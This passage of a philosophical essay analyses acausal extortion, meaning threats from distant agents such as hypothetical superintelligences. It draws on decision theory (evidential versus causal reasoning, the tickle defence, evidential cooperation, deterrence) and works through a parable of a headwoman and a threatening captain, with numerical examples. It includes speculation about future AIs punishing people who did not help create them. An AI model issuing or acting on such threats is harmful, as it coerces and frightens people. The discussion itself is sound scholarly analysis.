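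The person who started the discussion replied that the probabilities needn't cancel. We can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but we can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. In the same way, an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it seems more likely than one that punishes people for obeying the first. More people have heard of the simpler threat, so more people might respond to it. The same person also doubted that AIs with exactly opposite aims were equally likely, and thought that many different AIs might share an interest in people having helped to build one.

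Another participant answered that these AIs wouldn't form a natural group, because making one of them more likely makes others less likely. Giving in to the first threatener might also encourage others to make threats. On this view, nobody understands future minds well enough to say which demand is likely.

The imbalance matters more when the harm is larger. If the harm were 100,000 units, complying would be better whenever *a* exceeded *b* by more than 0.0002. A worried person can easily believe in a gap that small, but she would have to know that *a* exceeds *b* by that much, and she has no record of such agents to go by. The chess comparison doesn't help her, because anyone who knows the rules of chess can see why a queen is worth more, and no one has comparable rules for what distant agents would demand.

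### Beliefs that experience cannot fully test

Even agents far more capable than people might disagree about whether their choices are connected. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but the code is too complex for either to predict what the other will do. Alice notices that the programs have a similar structure and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably will too.

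Some beliefs about complex programs are easy to test. If Alice predicts that Bob will defect, she will eventually find out whether he does. Her belief about the connection between her choice and his is harder to check, because it covers what Bob would do if she cooperated and what he would do if she defected, and she will do only one of these. Over a lifetime, Alice may become very good at predicting what programs do and still have untested beliefs about what they would have done if she had chosen differently.

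The argument gives an example of how this could go wrong:

1. Alice considers binding herself to a rule that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate.
2. Her rules of thumb, learned from other programs, suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't bind herself.
3. Bob also considers what he would do if she bound herself, and concludes that he would cooperate.
4. He sees that she hasn't done so, and they fail to cooperate.

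Neither of their predictions has turned out false, because both were about what would happen if Alice bound herself, and she never did. They could repeat the mistake forever, no matter how much else they learned.

Alice and Bob might try to fix this by reasoning about each other's rules of thumb, but each would use their own rules of thumb to do so. Talking wouldn't necessarily help either. If Alice promises to cooperate whenever Bob says "coconut", Bob still has to judge whether a program that makes that promise would keep it. They could rewrite themselves to use the kind of proof described above, but each would first have to predict how the other would respond to the rewrite, and that prediction would be untested in the same way.

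Agents could also act at random now and then. If Alice occasionally binds herself even though she expects it to go badly, she may discover that Bob cooperates. But random acts can disrupt an arrangement that was working. One proponent of the argument is still fairly hopeful, and estimates a 20% chance that superintelligences trying only to coordinate would fail for this reason. The proponent hopes that very capable agents will arrive at similar rules of thumb because those rules work best in other situations.

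The headwoman is in a similar position. If she leaves the beach empty and no ship comes, she never learns whether the captain would have sworn if she had been the kind of person who puts out grain. A long history can partly make up for this. If timid villages have faced many more oaths than stubborn ones, she has evidence that captains respond to character, although the villages may have differed in other ways. A target thinking about a distant agent that nobody has met has no such history. The figures of 0.035 and 0.305 in the numerical example would then be guesses, and the target could get evidence about at most one of them.

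### Many distant agents at once

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is a proposal for cooperating across the universe without physical interaction, and it is the broadest case for links between distant choices. It doesn't require an agent to know any particular stranger well. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), begins with a game for 20 people who think alike. Each can add either $2 to every other player's winnings or $5 to her own. Each gets $5 if all add to their own winnings, and $38 if all give to the others. No player can influence the rest, but one player's generosity is evidence that the others will be generous too. Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we help to fulfil their aims when we can do so with little loss to our own, we gain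 evidence that they are doing the same for us.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred's 2024 set of replies to common objections, argues that even if the links are weak, they can add up. They repeat Oesterheld's example of a box of a million balls, where each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a blue one. Any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, a person whose choice is linked to only a small fraction of the agents out there may be linked to a great many in total.

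This helps someone who wants to do good across the universe more than it helps the target of a threat. If the headwoman's choice is linked to one responsive captain in a thousand, she still has to worry about whichever captain may be sailing towards her. If the captains without a link commit as often as they would against a village that complies, her refusal lowers the probability of an oath only from 0.305 to about 0.3047.

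Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, doubts that even the weak links are common. He wrote the essay in 2023 and had come to disagree with parts of it before publishing it. He argues that two people are linked only if, besides accepting the same decision theory, they process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, so that they reach the same view about whether they are linked. Buhler thinks such links are very fragile in humans. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even her own choices on two days may not be linked.

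Buhler then asks whether Alice, after lunch, is more likely to be linked to her earlier self before lunch or to a random stranger elsewhere in the universe who also accepts this kind of reasoning. He expects everyone to pick the earlier Alice. If so, links come mostly from shared origins, and agents with shared origins also tend to have similar values.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) similarly doubts that the idea gives humans or early AI systems any guidance, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Oesterheld, by contrast, holds that we are correlated with agents who have different values when we decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating only with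 agents who share our values would gain us little, since they already want what we want.

If Buhler and DiGiovanni are right, similarity is an especially poor defence against threats. The distant agents most likely to reason as the target does are also the least likely to threaten it, because an agent that shared the target's values would have little reason to.

A further difficulty is that distant agents face different options, as the headwoman and the captain do. Nguyen and Aldred mention an unpublished argument that this problem makes evidential cooperation irrelevant in practice. They are more optimistic, because they think very different agents could all make the same general commitment to benefit the others who make it. But a captain who had made that commitment would be unlikely to threaten villages.

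There could still be a link through prediction, because the captain can judge the headwoman's character without resembling her. Buhler's point about moods still implies a limit to his accuracy. If responsive agents predicted the target correctly 60% of the time instead of 95%, the probability of a commitment would be 0.14 given refusal and 0.20 given compliance. The target's resolve would still be evidence about the commitment, but far weaker than with the original figures.

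### Norms among distant agents

Critch, who worked on the programs that prove things about each other, thinks that stories about threats from a single distant mind are the wrong place to start. In the usual story, two civilizations simulate each other, including each other's simulations, until they reach a bargain. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports his argument that they would do better to write proofs or arguments about each other, which take much less computing power and avoid the endless chain of simulations.

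Critch also thinks that striking bargains one at a time would be inefficient. A civilization would gain more by working out what many others value and providing that, because all of them might then reward it. These civilizations could also settle on norms about how to treat one another, and support them by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls this *acausal normalcy*, and expects many of the norms to resemble ordinary human ones. He thinks moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask which rules would survive reflection by everyone subject to them.

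He thinks one likely norm is respect for boundaries, such as the skin around a body or the fence around a yard. Agents who accept this norm don't cross another's boundary without consent. By that standard, distant civilizations shouldn't interfere with Earth unless we agree to it, and a threat to burn a village would clearly violate the norm.

Someone who doubts that people are linked to distant agents can accept all this, because Critch's norms depend only on links among those agents. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have laws and relationships among themselves. The child may benefit from the adults' rules without having any say in them.

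Such norms would matter to the target by making threats rarer. Suppose they reduced the share of responsive agents in the numerical example from 0.30 to 0.05, and the other 0.25 never committed. Even if the target was certain to comply, the probability of a commitment would be only 0.0675, so the target would lose 6.75 on average by refusing and 20 by complying. Every theory considered so far would recommend refusing in the no-message version, and the target would be safe mainly because of the norms, not its own resolve.

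It is much less certain that the norms exist or that they cover people. The worried forum user suggested that superintelligences might respect one another's boundaries and still ignore ours, just as we kill microbes with soap. A very powerful agent may also have little to gain from norms that protect the weak. Critch himself stresses that such norms, unlike laws of physics, can be broken. Humans often break the ones they already accept, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and follow them.

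## Whether knowing your own reasoning uses up the correlation

Suppose the sceptics are wrong about this captain, and he can foresee much of what the headwoman will do. He must base his forecast on something, such as her upbringing or temper. If she knows the same things about herself, she can estimate the risk of an oath directly from them. She may then learn nothing more from her choice, since her resolve would reassure her only if she didn't know what caused it.

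### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In a simple medical example, a woman believes that a gene causes lung cancer and, by a separate route, makes people smoke. She thinks smoking itself is harmless. She slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to get cancer. Smoking would be a sign that she has the gene, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, since abstaining can't remove the gene.

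In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz sets out the standard reply on behalf of EDT, which Ahmed endorses. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a strong desire to. If the woman feels that desire, she already has evidence that she carries the gene, and if she doesn't, she already has evidence against it. Either way, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so EDT allows her to smoke. The desire *screens off* the act from the gene. Philosophers call this reply the *tickle defence*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the name with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger whenever the opaque box holds the million.

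The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent doesn't need a literal tickle, because she can know her own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) derives the result in a few lines, and the same derivation applies to the headwoman. Let C be whatever in her past made her stubborn, and suppose the captain judges her by C. Let T be a complete description of her beliefs and desires.

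1. C can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows T, refusal is therefore equally probable with or without C: P(refuse | T and C) = P(refuse | T and not C).
2. Independence of this kind runs both ways, so her choice gives her no evidence about C: P(C | T and refuse) = P(C | T and comply).
3. Only C connects her choice with the captain's oath, so her choice gives her no evidence about the oath either: P(commit | T and refuse) = P(commit | T).

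EDT and CDT then use the same probability and give the same advice. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning a common cause. In his view, an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and once she knows what those are, her act gives her no further evidence.

Critics have questioned both assumptions behind the defence. Bas van Fraassen imagined a gene that bypasses people's desires and affects whether those who intend to smoke actually do. Ahmed replies that such a person is really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this but doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires. Ahmed suggests, following Paul Horwich, that she couldn't apply a decision theory without knowing them. Schwarz answers that the theory only requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs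 and desires, which she might do reliably without being able to say what they are.

Schwarz gives an example in which the gene produces an overwhelming desire to smoke, so that its carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. The woman in his example doesn't carry the gene and only slightly prefers smoking, but she can't tell how strong her desire is. Since carriers always smoke, abstaining would show her that she doesn't carry the gene. She should therefore abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT, as in the original case. Schwarz isn't entirely sure the story is coherent.

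Becoming confident of her choice doesn't stop it from being evidence before she decides, either. While the woman is only fairly confident that she will smoke, learning that she will would still be bad news. Once she is certain, it is no longer news, but by then she has decided, and the expected value of abstaining is undefined. Likewise, a headwoman who is 90% sure that she will leave the beach empty can still learn something from what she finally does.

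Eells also assumed that the hidden cause doesn't determine which decision rule the agent follows, which may be false in the captain's case. If he asks whether the headwoman reasons as a causalist or as an evidentialist, her choice can still give her evidence about whether he will carry out the threat, unless she knows her own decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires.

### When the target notices its first leaning

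An addition to the no-message example shows how much self-knowledge can matter. Suppose that responsive agents foresee only the target's early leaning, the option it favours before it has thought the matter through, and not its final choice. They commit if it leans towards compliance. The target initially considers each leaning equally likely, and its leaning matches its final choice 95% of the time.

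If a target hasn't noticed its leaning, its choice is a 95% reliable sign of how it leaned. The figures are therefore the same as before, 0.035 if it refuses and 0.305 if it complies, a difference of 0.27.

Now suppose the target notices which way it is leaning before it chooses. If it leans towards refusal, only an unconditional agent would have committed, and the probability is 0.02. If it leans towards compliance, every responsive agent would have committed too, and the probability is 0.32. In either case, the probability is the same whether the target then refuses or complies, so the earlier difference of 0.27 between those choices drops to zero.

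Under EDT, a target that leans towards refusal should refuse, since it expects to lose 2 by refusing and 20 by complying. A target that leans towards compliance should comply, since it expects to lose 32 by refusing. CDT recommends the same choice as EDT in each case. So the tickle defence makes the two theories agree, but they recommend refusal only to a target that already leans towards it. A headwoman who notices herself reaching for the grain sacks has learned that the captain probably expected her to comply, and changing her mind now won't give her a reason to think otherwise.

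It matters what the distant agent reads. Suppose instead that it works through the target's reasoning to the end and predicts the final choice, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the leaning. The probability of a commitment is then as follows:

| Early leaning | Final choice | If the distant agent reads the leaning | If the distant agent computes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.02 | 0.035 |
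| Refuse | Comply | 0.02 | 0.305 |
| Comply | Refuse | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| Comply | Comply | 0.32 | 0.305 |

In the last column, the choice still makes a difference of 0.27 after the target has noticed its leaning. No earlier state screens off the choice, because the prediction depends on where the reasoning ends. EDT therefore recommends that both kinds of target refuse. A causalist target that noticed a leaning towards compliance would average the probability of a commitment, weighted by what it expects to do, get about 0.29, and comply. Followers of FDT would also distinguish these cases, since only in the second case does the distant agent compute the output they are choosing.

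When the distant agent can read the target's leanings, an evidentialist target would rather not look at them itself. It expects to lose 3.5 units if it refuses without looking. If it looks, it is equally likely to find that it leaned towards refusal and lose 2, or that it leaned towards compliance and lose 20, which is an average loss of 11. It would therefore give up as much as 7.5 units to avoid looking, provided that its decision about looking isn't itself evidence of how it leans.

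But if a target always refuses without looking, and its leaning is still equally likely to go either way, it loses 2 half the time and 32 the other half, for an average of 17. Its average loss would have been 6 lower if it had looked. The 17 differs from the 3.5 because this target's choice can't match its leaning 95% of the time. The 3.5 describes refusers in a population whose members mostly act on their first impulse, so it doesn't apply to a target that refuses on principle. The smoking lesion problem has a similar weakness, because if everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking couldn't be more common among carriers of the gene.

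### Deliberation in place of full self-knowledge

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, but objected that a decision theory should also guide people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that CDT is also hard for people to follow, since they have to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that it is fair to compare the two theories at their best. In his own version of the defence, the agent learns about herself by deliberating, rather than knowing herself completely from the start.

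An earlier model by Skyrms had seemed to show that this wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem. In that model, taking one box is strong evidence of the million while the agent is undecided, so she starts to favour one box. The evidence weakens as she becomes certain of either choice, and she stops when both options look equally good. By then she is nearly certain she will take one box, but in Skyrms's words she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

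Huttegger asks why a deliberator should stop thinking just because two options are tied. In Huttegger's model, the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both move closer together for as long as she deliberates, however sure she is of her choice. Her inclination still follows whichever option currently looks better. She may favour one box for a while, but with $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 at stake in the other, taking both looks better once the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001. She ends up certain that she will take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

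Eells had tried a different repair, in which an agent who urgently needs to decide avoids lingering between options. Huttegger thinks this changes the theory too much, because being hasty or slow is a trait that doesn't appear in an agent's preferences.

His own model is limited to an agent who acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. If she thinks a predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, introspection won't give her all of his evidence, and she may still learn something from her choice. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in that belief, but it leaves her uncomfortably placed, partly choosing and partly watching hidden forces determine her choice. The headwoman may well be in that position, because a captain who has raided these islands for decades might have noticed habits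 in her people that she has never noticed in herself.

Even if she has integrity, the result may not carry over from Newcomb's problem to the threat. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, so it is the only answer left once the correlation has gone. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, devised a case in which neither option is better whatever the facts are. He is in a cinema and badly wants popcorn, but he is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that he will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the flashed word influences him. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn.

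Sobel thinks the man in the popcorn example should obviously stay in his seat. Under EDT, going looks better from the start. As he deliberates, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end, he may believe there is popcorn whether he goes or not. The correlation has then disappeared, as Eells said it would, but only after leading him to believe there is popcorn. An evidentialist headwoman who began by expecting to comply could reason the same way. Refusal looks better, so she becomes confident that she will refuse and concludes that no captain has sworn, although all she has learned about the captain comes from her own growing wish to refuse.

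Jeffrey tried to avoid such results by adding a test of ratifiability to EDT, much like the one Fusco uses for CDT. Sobel argues that in the popcorn case, going passes this test and staying fails it, so adding the test doesn't help. The test can't settle the threat case either, because refusing and complying both pass. Jeffrey gave it up as a general solution because of a prisoner's dilemma from van Fraassen, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too.

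Khan found a general way to tell when the details of deliberation matter. She applied Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 units and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. The traveller has one probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and another that he is there if she flees. If these move towards each other at the same rate, their starting total determines what she does. She ends up fleeing if it is below 0.9 and staying if it is above 0.9. A causalist who deliberates would settle on fleeing with a probability of about 0.474, and the evidentialist traveller can match that only if her deliberation happens to arrive at exactly that point.

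Newcomb's problem is different because the two options can never tie once the correlation is gone. Khan proves that where such a tie is impossible, any deliberation that removes the correlation leads to the same act. Where a tie is possible, the act may depend on how the agent deliberates.

The threat belongs to the less tidy group. Refusing and complying are tied when P(commit | refuse) is 0.20, and that can happen after the correlation has gone. Suppose the target starts with P(commit | refuse) at 0.035 and P(commit | comply) at 0.305. If it moves both at the same rate, they meet at 0.17, and it refuses. If it moves only P(commit | refuse), they meet at 0.305, and it complies. If complying cost 15, a target that moved both would switch from refusing to complying when P(commit | refuse) passed 0.15.

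Moving both probabilities at the same rate also lets the target predict how deliberation will change its credence. A target that is 30% confident of refusing starts with an overall credence of 0.224 in a commitment, and it can work out before deliberating that this will fall to 0.17. But if it knows that more thought will lower its credence, it should have lowered it already.

### Expecting to be reassured

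The averaging rule from the causalists' argument about learning applies here too: a person's present credence must equal the average of those she might have after learning more. Suppose the target is equally likely to end in refusal or in compliance:

P(commit) = 0.5 × 0.035 + 0.5 × 0.305 = 0.17

The agent's credence that the threat will be carried out starts at 0.17 and will end at either 0.035 or 0.305. Those two figures average 0.17, so the agent can't expect deliberation to lower its credence on average, though it may hope for the lower figure. The same holds when it notices which way it is leaning, since 0.02 and 0.32 also average 0.17.

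If the headwoman observes her own thoughts as she might observe the weather, this rule applies to her. Her resolve can reassure her tonight only because she might have wavered instead, and wavering would have frightened her. If she had been certain all along that she would be resolute, her resolve would not reassure her, because she should already have put the risk at 0.035.

The rule also casts doubt on the causalist target described earlier, which reasoned step by step from a 50% chance of refusing to certain refusal. As it did so, its credence in a commitment fell from 0.17 to 0.035. Anyone who knew its method and starting point could have predicted that drop and gone straight to 0.035. The initial 0.17 makes sense only if the target hadn't yet worked out where its reasoning would lead.

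Defenders of free choice reply that the headwoman doesn't have to wait and see whether she will refuse, because she can decide to. On their view, an estimate that she is 50% likely to refuse doesn't bind her. She may raise it to 100% because she sees good reasons to refuse, even if one of those reasons is that refusers seldom face an oath.

This frees her from the rule, but the figure of 0.035 describes how often captains swear against people who refuse. If her belief that she will refuse rests on her decision and not on evidence about what she is like, can she still use that belief as evidence of what the captain thought of her? The philosopher Frank Ramsey would have said no. He held that while we are making a choice, we can't treat it as evidence about the past, although other people can, and so can we later. If he was right, the headwoman can decide freely to refuse, but she gets no reassurance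 from her decision until afterwards.

An evidentialist can answer that captains foresee free decisions as well as unfree ones. If this captain judged correctly how she would use her freedom, her decision is evidence about him even while she is making it. Huttegger takes a middle position, that a choice stops being evidence about the past for an agent with integrity who has thought enough, but not for everyone.

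### Can a chooser predict her own choice?

All of this assumes that the target can have a credence about what it is about to choose. There seems to be something wrong with forecasting one's own decisions. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), the philosopher Stephen White describes a friend who comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but explains that he is simply predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White sees a kind of bad faith in this, because the friend is speculating about something that is his to decide. A causalist target that complies because it is only 30% confident that it will refuse seems rather like this friend.

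The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a person can't have such credences while deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that nobody can coherently work out what to do and predict what she will do at the same time. He was replying to Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines two arguments for this view.

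One is about betting. On a common account, you can measure a person's credence in something by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose the headwoman is inclined to refuse, and someone offers her a bet that she will. She can accept at almost any odds, because she can make sure she wins. If someone offered her a net gain of 40 units for complying, she might take that bet instead and carry the grain down. Her willingness to bet would depend on what she stood to gain, so it would reveal nothing about how likely she had thought each act was.

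The other argument is that credences about your own acts are useless because they can't help you choose. That isn't true under CDT, because the target's confidence that it will refuse the threat determines whether refusing looks better. Under EDT, it makes no difference whether that confidence is 0.3 or 0.7. But EDT calculates P(commit | refuse) by dividing by the probability of refusing, so an evidentialist without credences about her own acts would have to define conditional probability in some other way.

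In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the arguments of Spohn, Levi and others, and proposes several uses for credences about one's own options. According to Vavova, he thinks their thesis has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream views of knowledge and decision. He also asks why an agent should know less about her own mind than other people do. The headwoman's neighbours can all have opinions about whether she will leave grain out, so it would be strange if she alone had none whenever she began to deliberate.

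Liu and Price (2018) explain the gap by what philosophers call *transparency*. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining normally looks out of the window, not into her own mind. Similarly, when the headwoman asks herself whether she will refuse, she considers the reasons for refusing. Her neighbours can't answer the question that way, so they have to predict her choice.

In a later paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that the two sides often disagree only about words. Joyce rejects Spohn and Levi's thesis that agents can't have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. But he also holds that an agent who regards herself as free needn't fit those beliefs to the evidence she already has about what she will do. Liu and Price think this amounts to the same thesis, with Joyce using "belief" for what Spohn and Levi would call an intention.

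If they are right, both camps can say much the same about the threat. The rule about average credences doesn't apply to the headwoman while she is choosing, either because she has no credence in her own refusal or because she can change that credence by deciding. It does apply when she thinks about choices she isn't making yet, so if on Sunday she plans to think the matter over on Monday, she can't count on Monday's thinking to lower the risk.

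A prediction about your own choice can also make itself false. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers an agent whose beliefs about how he will act influence what he does. He may either predict himself wrongly or act against his preferences. She compares the problem with the proof that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop running. The traveller to Damascus faces something like this, but the target of a threat doesn't, because its expectations about its own choice tend to be self-fulfilling.

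### Which evidence should a successor use?

An agent can sometimes decide in advance what evidence its later choices will depend on. For example, the headwoman might leave a steward in charge and tell him which news to consider. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what a follower of EDT would want from the agent that acts for it later, either a separate agent or a modified version of itself.

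In his first example, Alice and Bob each choose one of two programs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. One program always defects. The other cooperates if its own cooperation is good enough evidence that its counterpart cooperates. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the second program, and that two such programs would almost certainly act alike. If she also chose it, her program would pay $1 for an expected return of $5. But Alice believes that her choice of a program is no evidence about Bob's choice, or about what his program will do. She does better by choosing the defector, because she doesn't want her program to act on a correlation with Bob's program that her own choice doesn't have.

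She does want it to find out more about the correlations she had when she chose it. Finnveden shows that she should be most interested in who could influence her. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a strength of 0.5 and none in the other direction. Each of them can pay $1 to send one of the others $3. Alice gains $0.50 on average by paying Carol, who influences her, because this is evidence that Bob reasons in the same way and pays Alice, who influences him.

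Alice can pay $0.10 to find out whether one of these connections, whichever she chooses, is complete or absent. If she checks her own influence on Bob and pays him only if it exists, her average gain falls to $0.15, because Bob will then probably check his influence on Carol and often pay nothing. If she instead checks Carol's influence on her, her average gain rises to $0.90, because Bob will then probably check Alice's influence on him and pay in exactly the cases where her choice made a difference.

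Alice's own choice is the only fact her successor mustn't use when it estimates these connections. If it takes for granted that she paid, it gives her paying a probability of 1 whatever Carol does. Carol then seems to have no influence on her, and the reason for paying Carol disappears. A steward would make the same mistake if he reasoned that nobody else's choice could still depend on the headwoman's policy because she had already settled it.

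Other evidence doesn't destroy influence in this way. Let x and y be Carol's two options, and measure her influence by how much more probable Alice's payment is given x than given y. If a piece of evidence *e* is equally probable under x and under y, then:

Σ P(*e*) × [P(Alice pays | x, *e*) − P(Alice pays | y, *e*)] = P(Alice pays | x) − P(Alice pays | y)

The sum runs over all the possible evidence. Learning *e* may strengthen or weaken the connection, but the connection's average strength across these possibilities stays the same, just as a person's average credence does.

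The proof depends on what Finnveden calls the "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, nothing one agent does changes the probability of anything another agent observes, except that other agent's own choice and its results. He makes this assumption to study agents who are connected because they reason alike, and to set aside agents who predict one another. It excludes every responsive agent in the numerical example, both those that compute the target's choice and those that read its leaning.

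The early leaning shows why the assumption is needed. A leaning towards refusal has a probability of 0.95 given refusal and 0.05 given compliance, so it isn't equally probable under the two choices. When the target learns which way it leaned, the connection between its choice and a commitment drops from 0.27 to zero in both cases. The average strength therefore drops to zero too, and an evidentialist target can foresee that learning its leaning will remove the connection.

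Finnveden thinks that an agent in Newcomb's problem probably should care whether the predictor is any good. The headwoman has the same reason to ask about the captain. In the earlier case where complying meant losing only 10, EDT favored refusing good judges and complying with guessers. If responsive captains are equally likely to be either, and she can't tell which she faces, she would lose 10.25 on average by refusing, so she would put out the grain and lose 10. If an old sailor could first tell her which kind of captain he is, her average loss would fall to 6.75. The sailor's information doesn't depend on what she is going to do, so it would be worth up to 3.25 units to her.

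## Whether the threatener responds to predicted refusal

Refusal lowers the chance of a commitment only if foreseeing it would deter the distant agent. An old sailor could tell the headwoman how well a captain judges character, but a captain who foresees that she will leave the beach empty may still swear the oath, in which case her resolve does not protect her. Whether foreseeing refusal deters the agent depends on what it stands to gain and lose by committing, including what it would have to do if the threat failed.

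### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Once the captain finds the beach empty, his only reason to burn the village is that he bound himself in advance. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which concerns who had the final opportunity to prevent an accident. A threatener tries to leave that opportunity to the other side, like a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop. If the other side sees this and gives way, the threatener doesn't have to carry out the threat.

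The economist Reinhard Selten turned the problem into a formal test called *subgame perfection*. Each player's plan must still be worth following at every point the game could reach, including points it won't reach if everyone follows their plans. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten credited Schelling with raising the question of how people commit themselves, which the game theory of the time had assumed away.

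Econlib illustrates the test with a chain of shops that threatens a price war against any rival that opens nearby. A rival that believes the threat stays away. But a price war would also lose the chain money, so a rival that works this out opens its shop and expects no war. This holds even if the chain has shops in twenty towns and could fight the first few rivals to frighten the rest. In the twentieth town, it has nobody left to frighten, so it won't fight there. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't frighten the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

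Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, was disturbed by how much this conclusion differs from how people would plausibly behave, and thought that explaining their behaviour required a theory of limited rationality. Economists later showed that if the rivals have some doubt about the chain's motives, the chain can gain by fighting the early ones to build a reputation.

An oath sworn in front of a crew passes Selten's test if the captain would lose more by breaking it than by going through with the burning. A silent agent that nobody else will ever hear of has no reputation to lose. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann says it may be hard to show commitment to a threat that can be carried out only long after the conflict is over. He also suggests that targets might ignore threats from an agent that follows CDT and can't bind itself.

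The numerical example assumes that every commitment holds. If a committed agent carries out the harm with probability *q*, a target that hears of the commitment expects to lose 100*q* by refusing and 20 by complying. Even CDT recommends refusing if *q* is below 0.20.

### Can it be rational to carry out a failed threat?

During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether an agent could have good reason to carry out a failed threat when nothing external forced it to. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation is right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to act on it. Intentions usually matter because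 of the acts they lead to, but this one also affects what the adversary does, and if it deters the attack, the nation never retaliates.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form such an intention. It can promise itself that it will retaliate, but rationally intending to do something requires seeing reasons to do it. The agent sees reasons to have the intention but none to carry it out. To form the intention, it would first have to make itself less rational or less good.

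David Gauthier took the opposite view in 1984. As *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) explains, he argued that if forming the intention to retaliate best serves the agent's ends, then carrying it out is rational. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, judged the two acts separately, arguing that it can be right to form the intention today and wrong to retaliate tomorrow, even though the first may cause the second. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sided with Gauthier, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

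The target mainly needs to predict what the distant agent will do. Lewis points out that an agent can't form an intention just by muttering "I shall". It has to give itself something that would move it to act, such as a new desire. Carrying out the threat would satisfy that desire, even if it went against the agent's desires overall. A captain who has made himself vengeful in this way will burn the village, and the headwoman gains nothing by showing that he is being irrational.

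Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, partly withdrew his earlier view by distinguishing threats from assurances. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. One assures the other that he will return her help, although he is about to move to Florida and would gain by breaking his word. If he keeps it, he is still better off than if he had never given it, because then he would have harvested alone. Gauthier also imagines a farmer who threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, he has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had said nothing. Carrying out a single failed threat therefore fails Gauthier's new test, which requires that keeping a commitment leave the agent better off than if he had never made one.

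Gauthier allows a general policy of making and enforcing threats if it brings enough benefit overall. But he excludes any "apocalyptic" threat, one whose failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

His test also applies to the headwoman. Her policy of refusing is rather like a threat, since it is meant to stop captains from swearing oaths and may require her to accept a burning she could have avoided. If she will face a captain only once, the policy fails the test as soon as she hears of an oath, because refusing will now lose her 100 units and without the policy she would have lost at most 20. If a different captain may come each year, the policy can pass. A village that gives in when threatened loses 6.1 units a year on average, so after 14 quiet years a village that refuses has saved about 85, which is more than the extra 80 it loses by refusing this year.

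Gauthier suggests that resistance may be the rational response to people who make threats, and that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people. But by his test, a target that will face only one distant agent can't justify refusing by the losses that a policy of refusal prevents on other occasions.

### When a policy of refusal pays

An updateless target judges its policy in advance, so it needs to know how many distant agents its refusal would deter. Let *r* be the probability that the distant agent is responsive, *u* the probability that it is unconditional, and *a* the accuracy of a responsive agent's predictions. Let *h* be the threatened harm and *d* the loss from meeting the demand.

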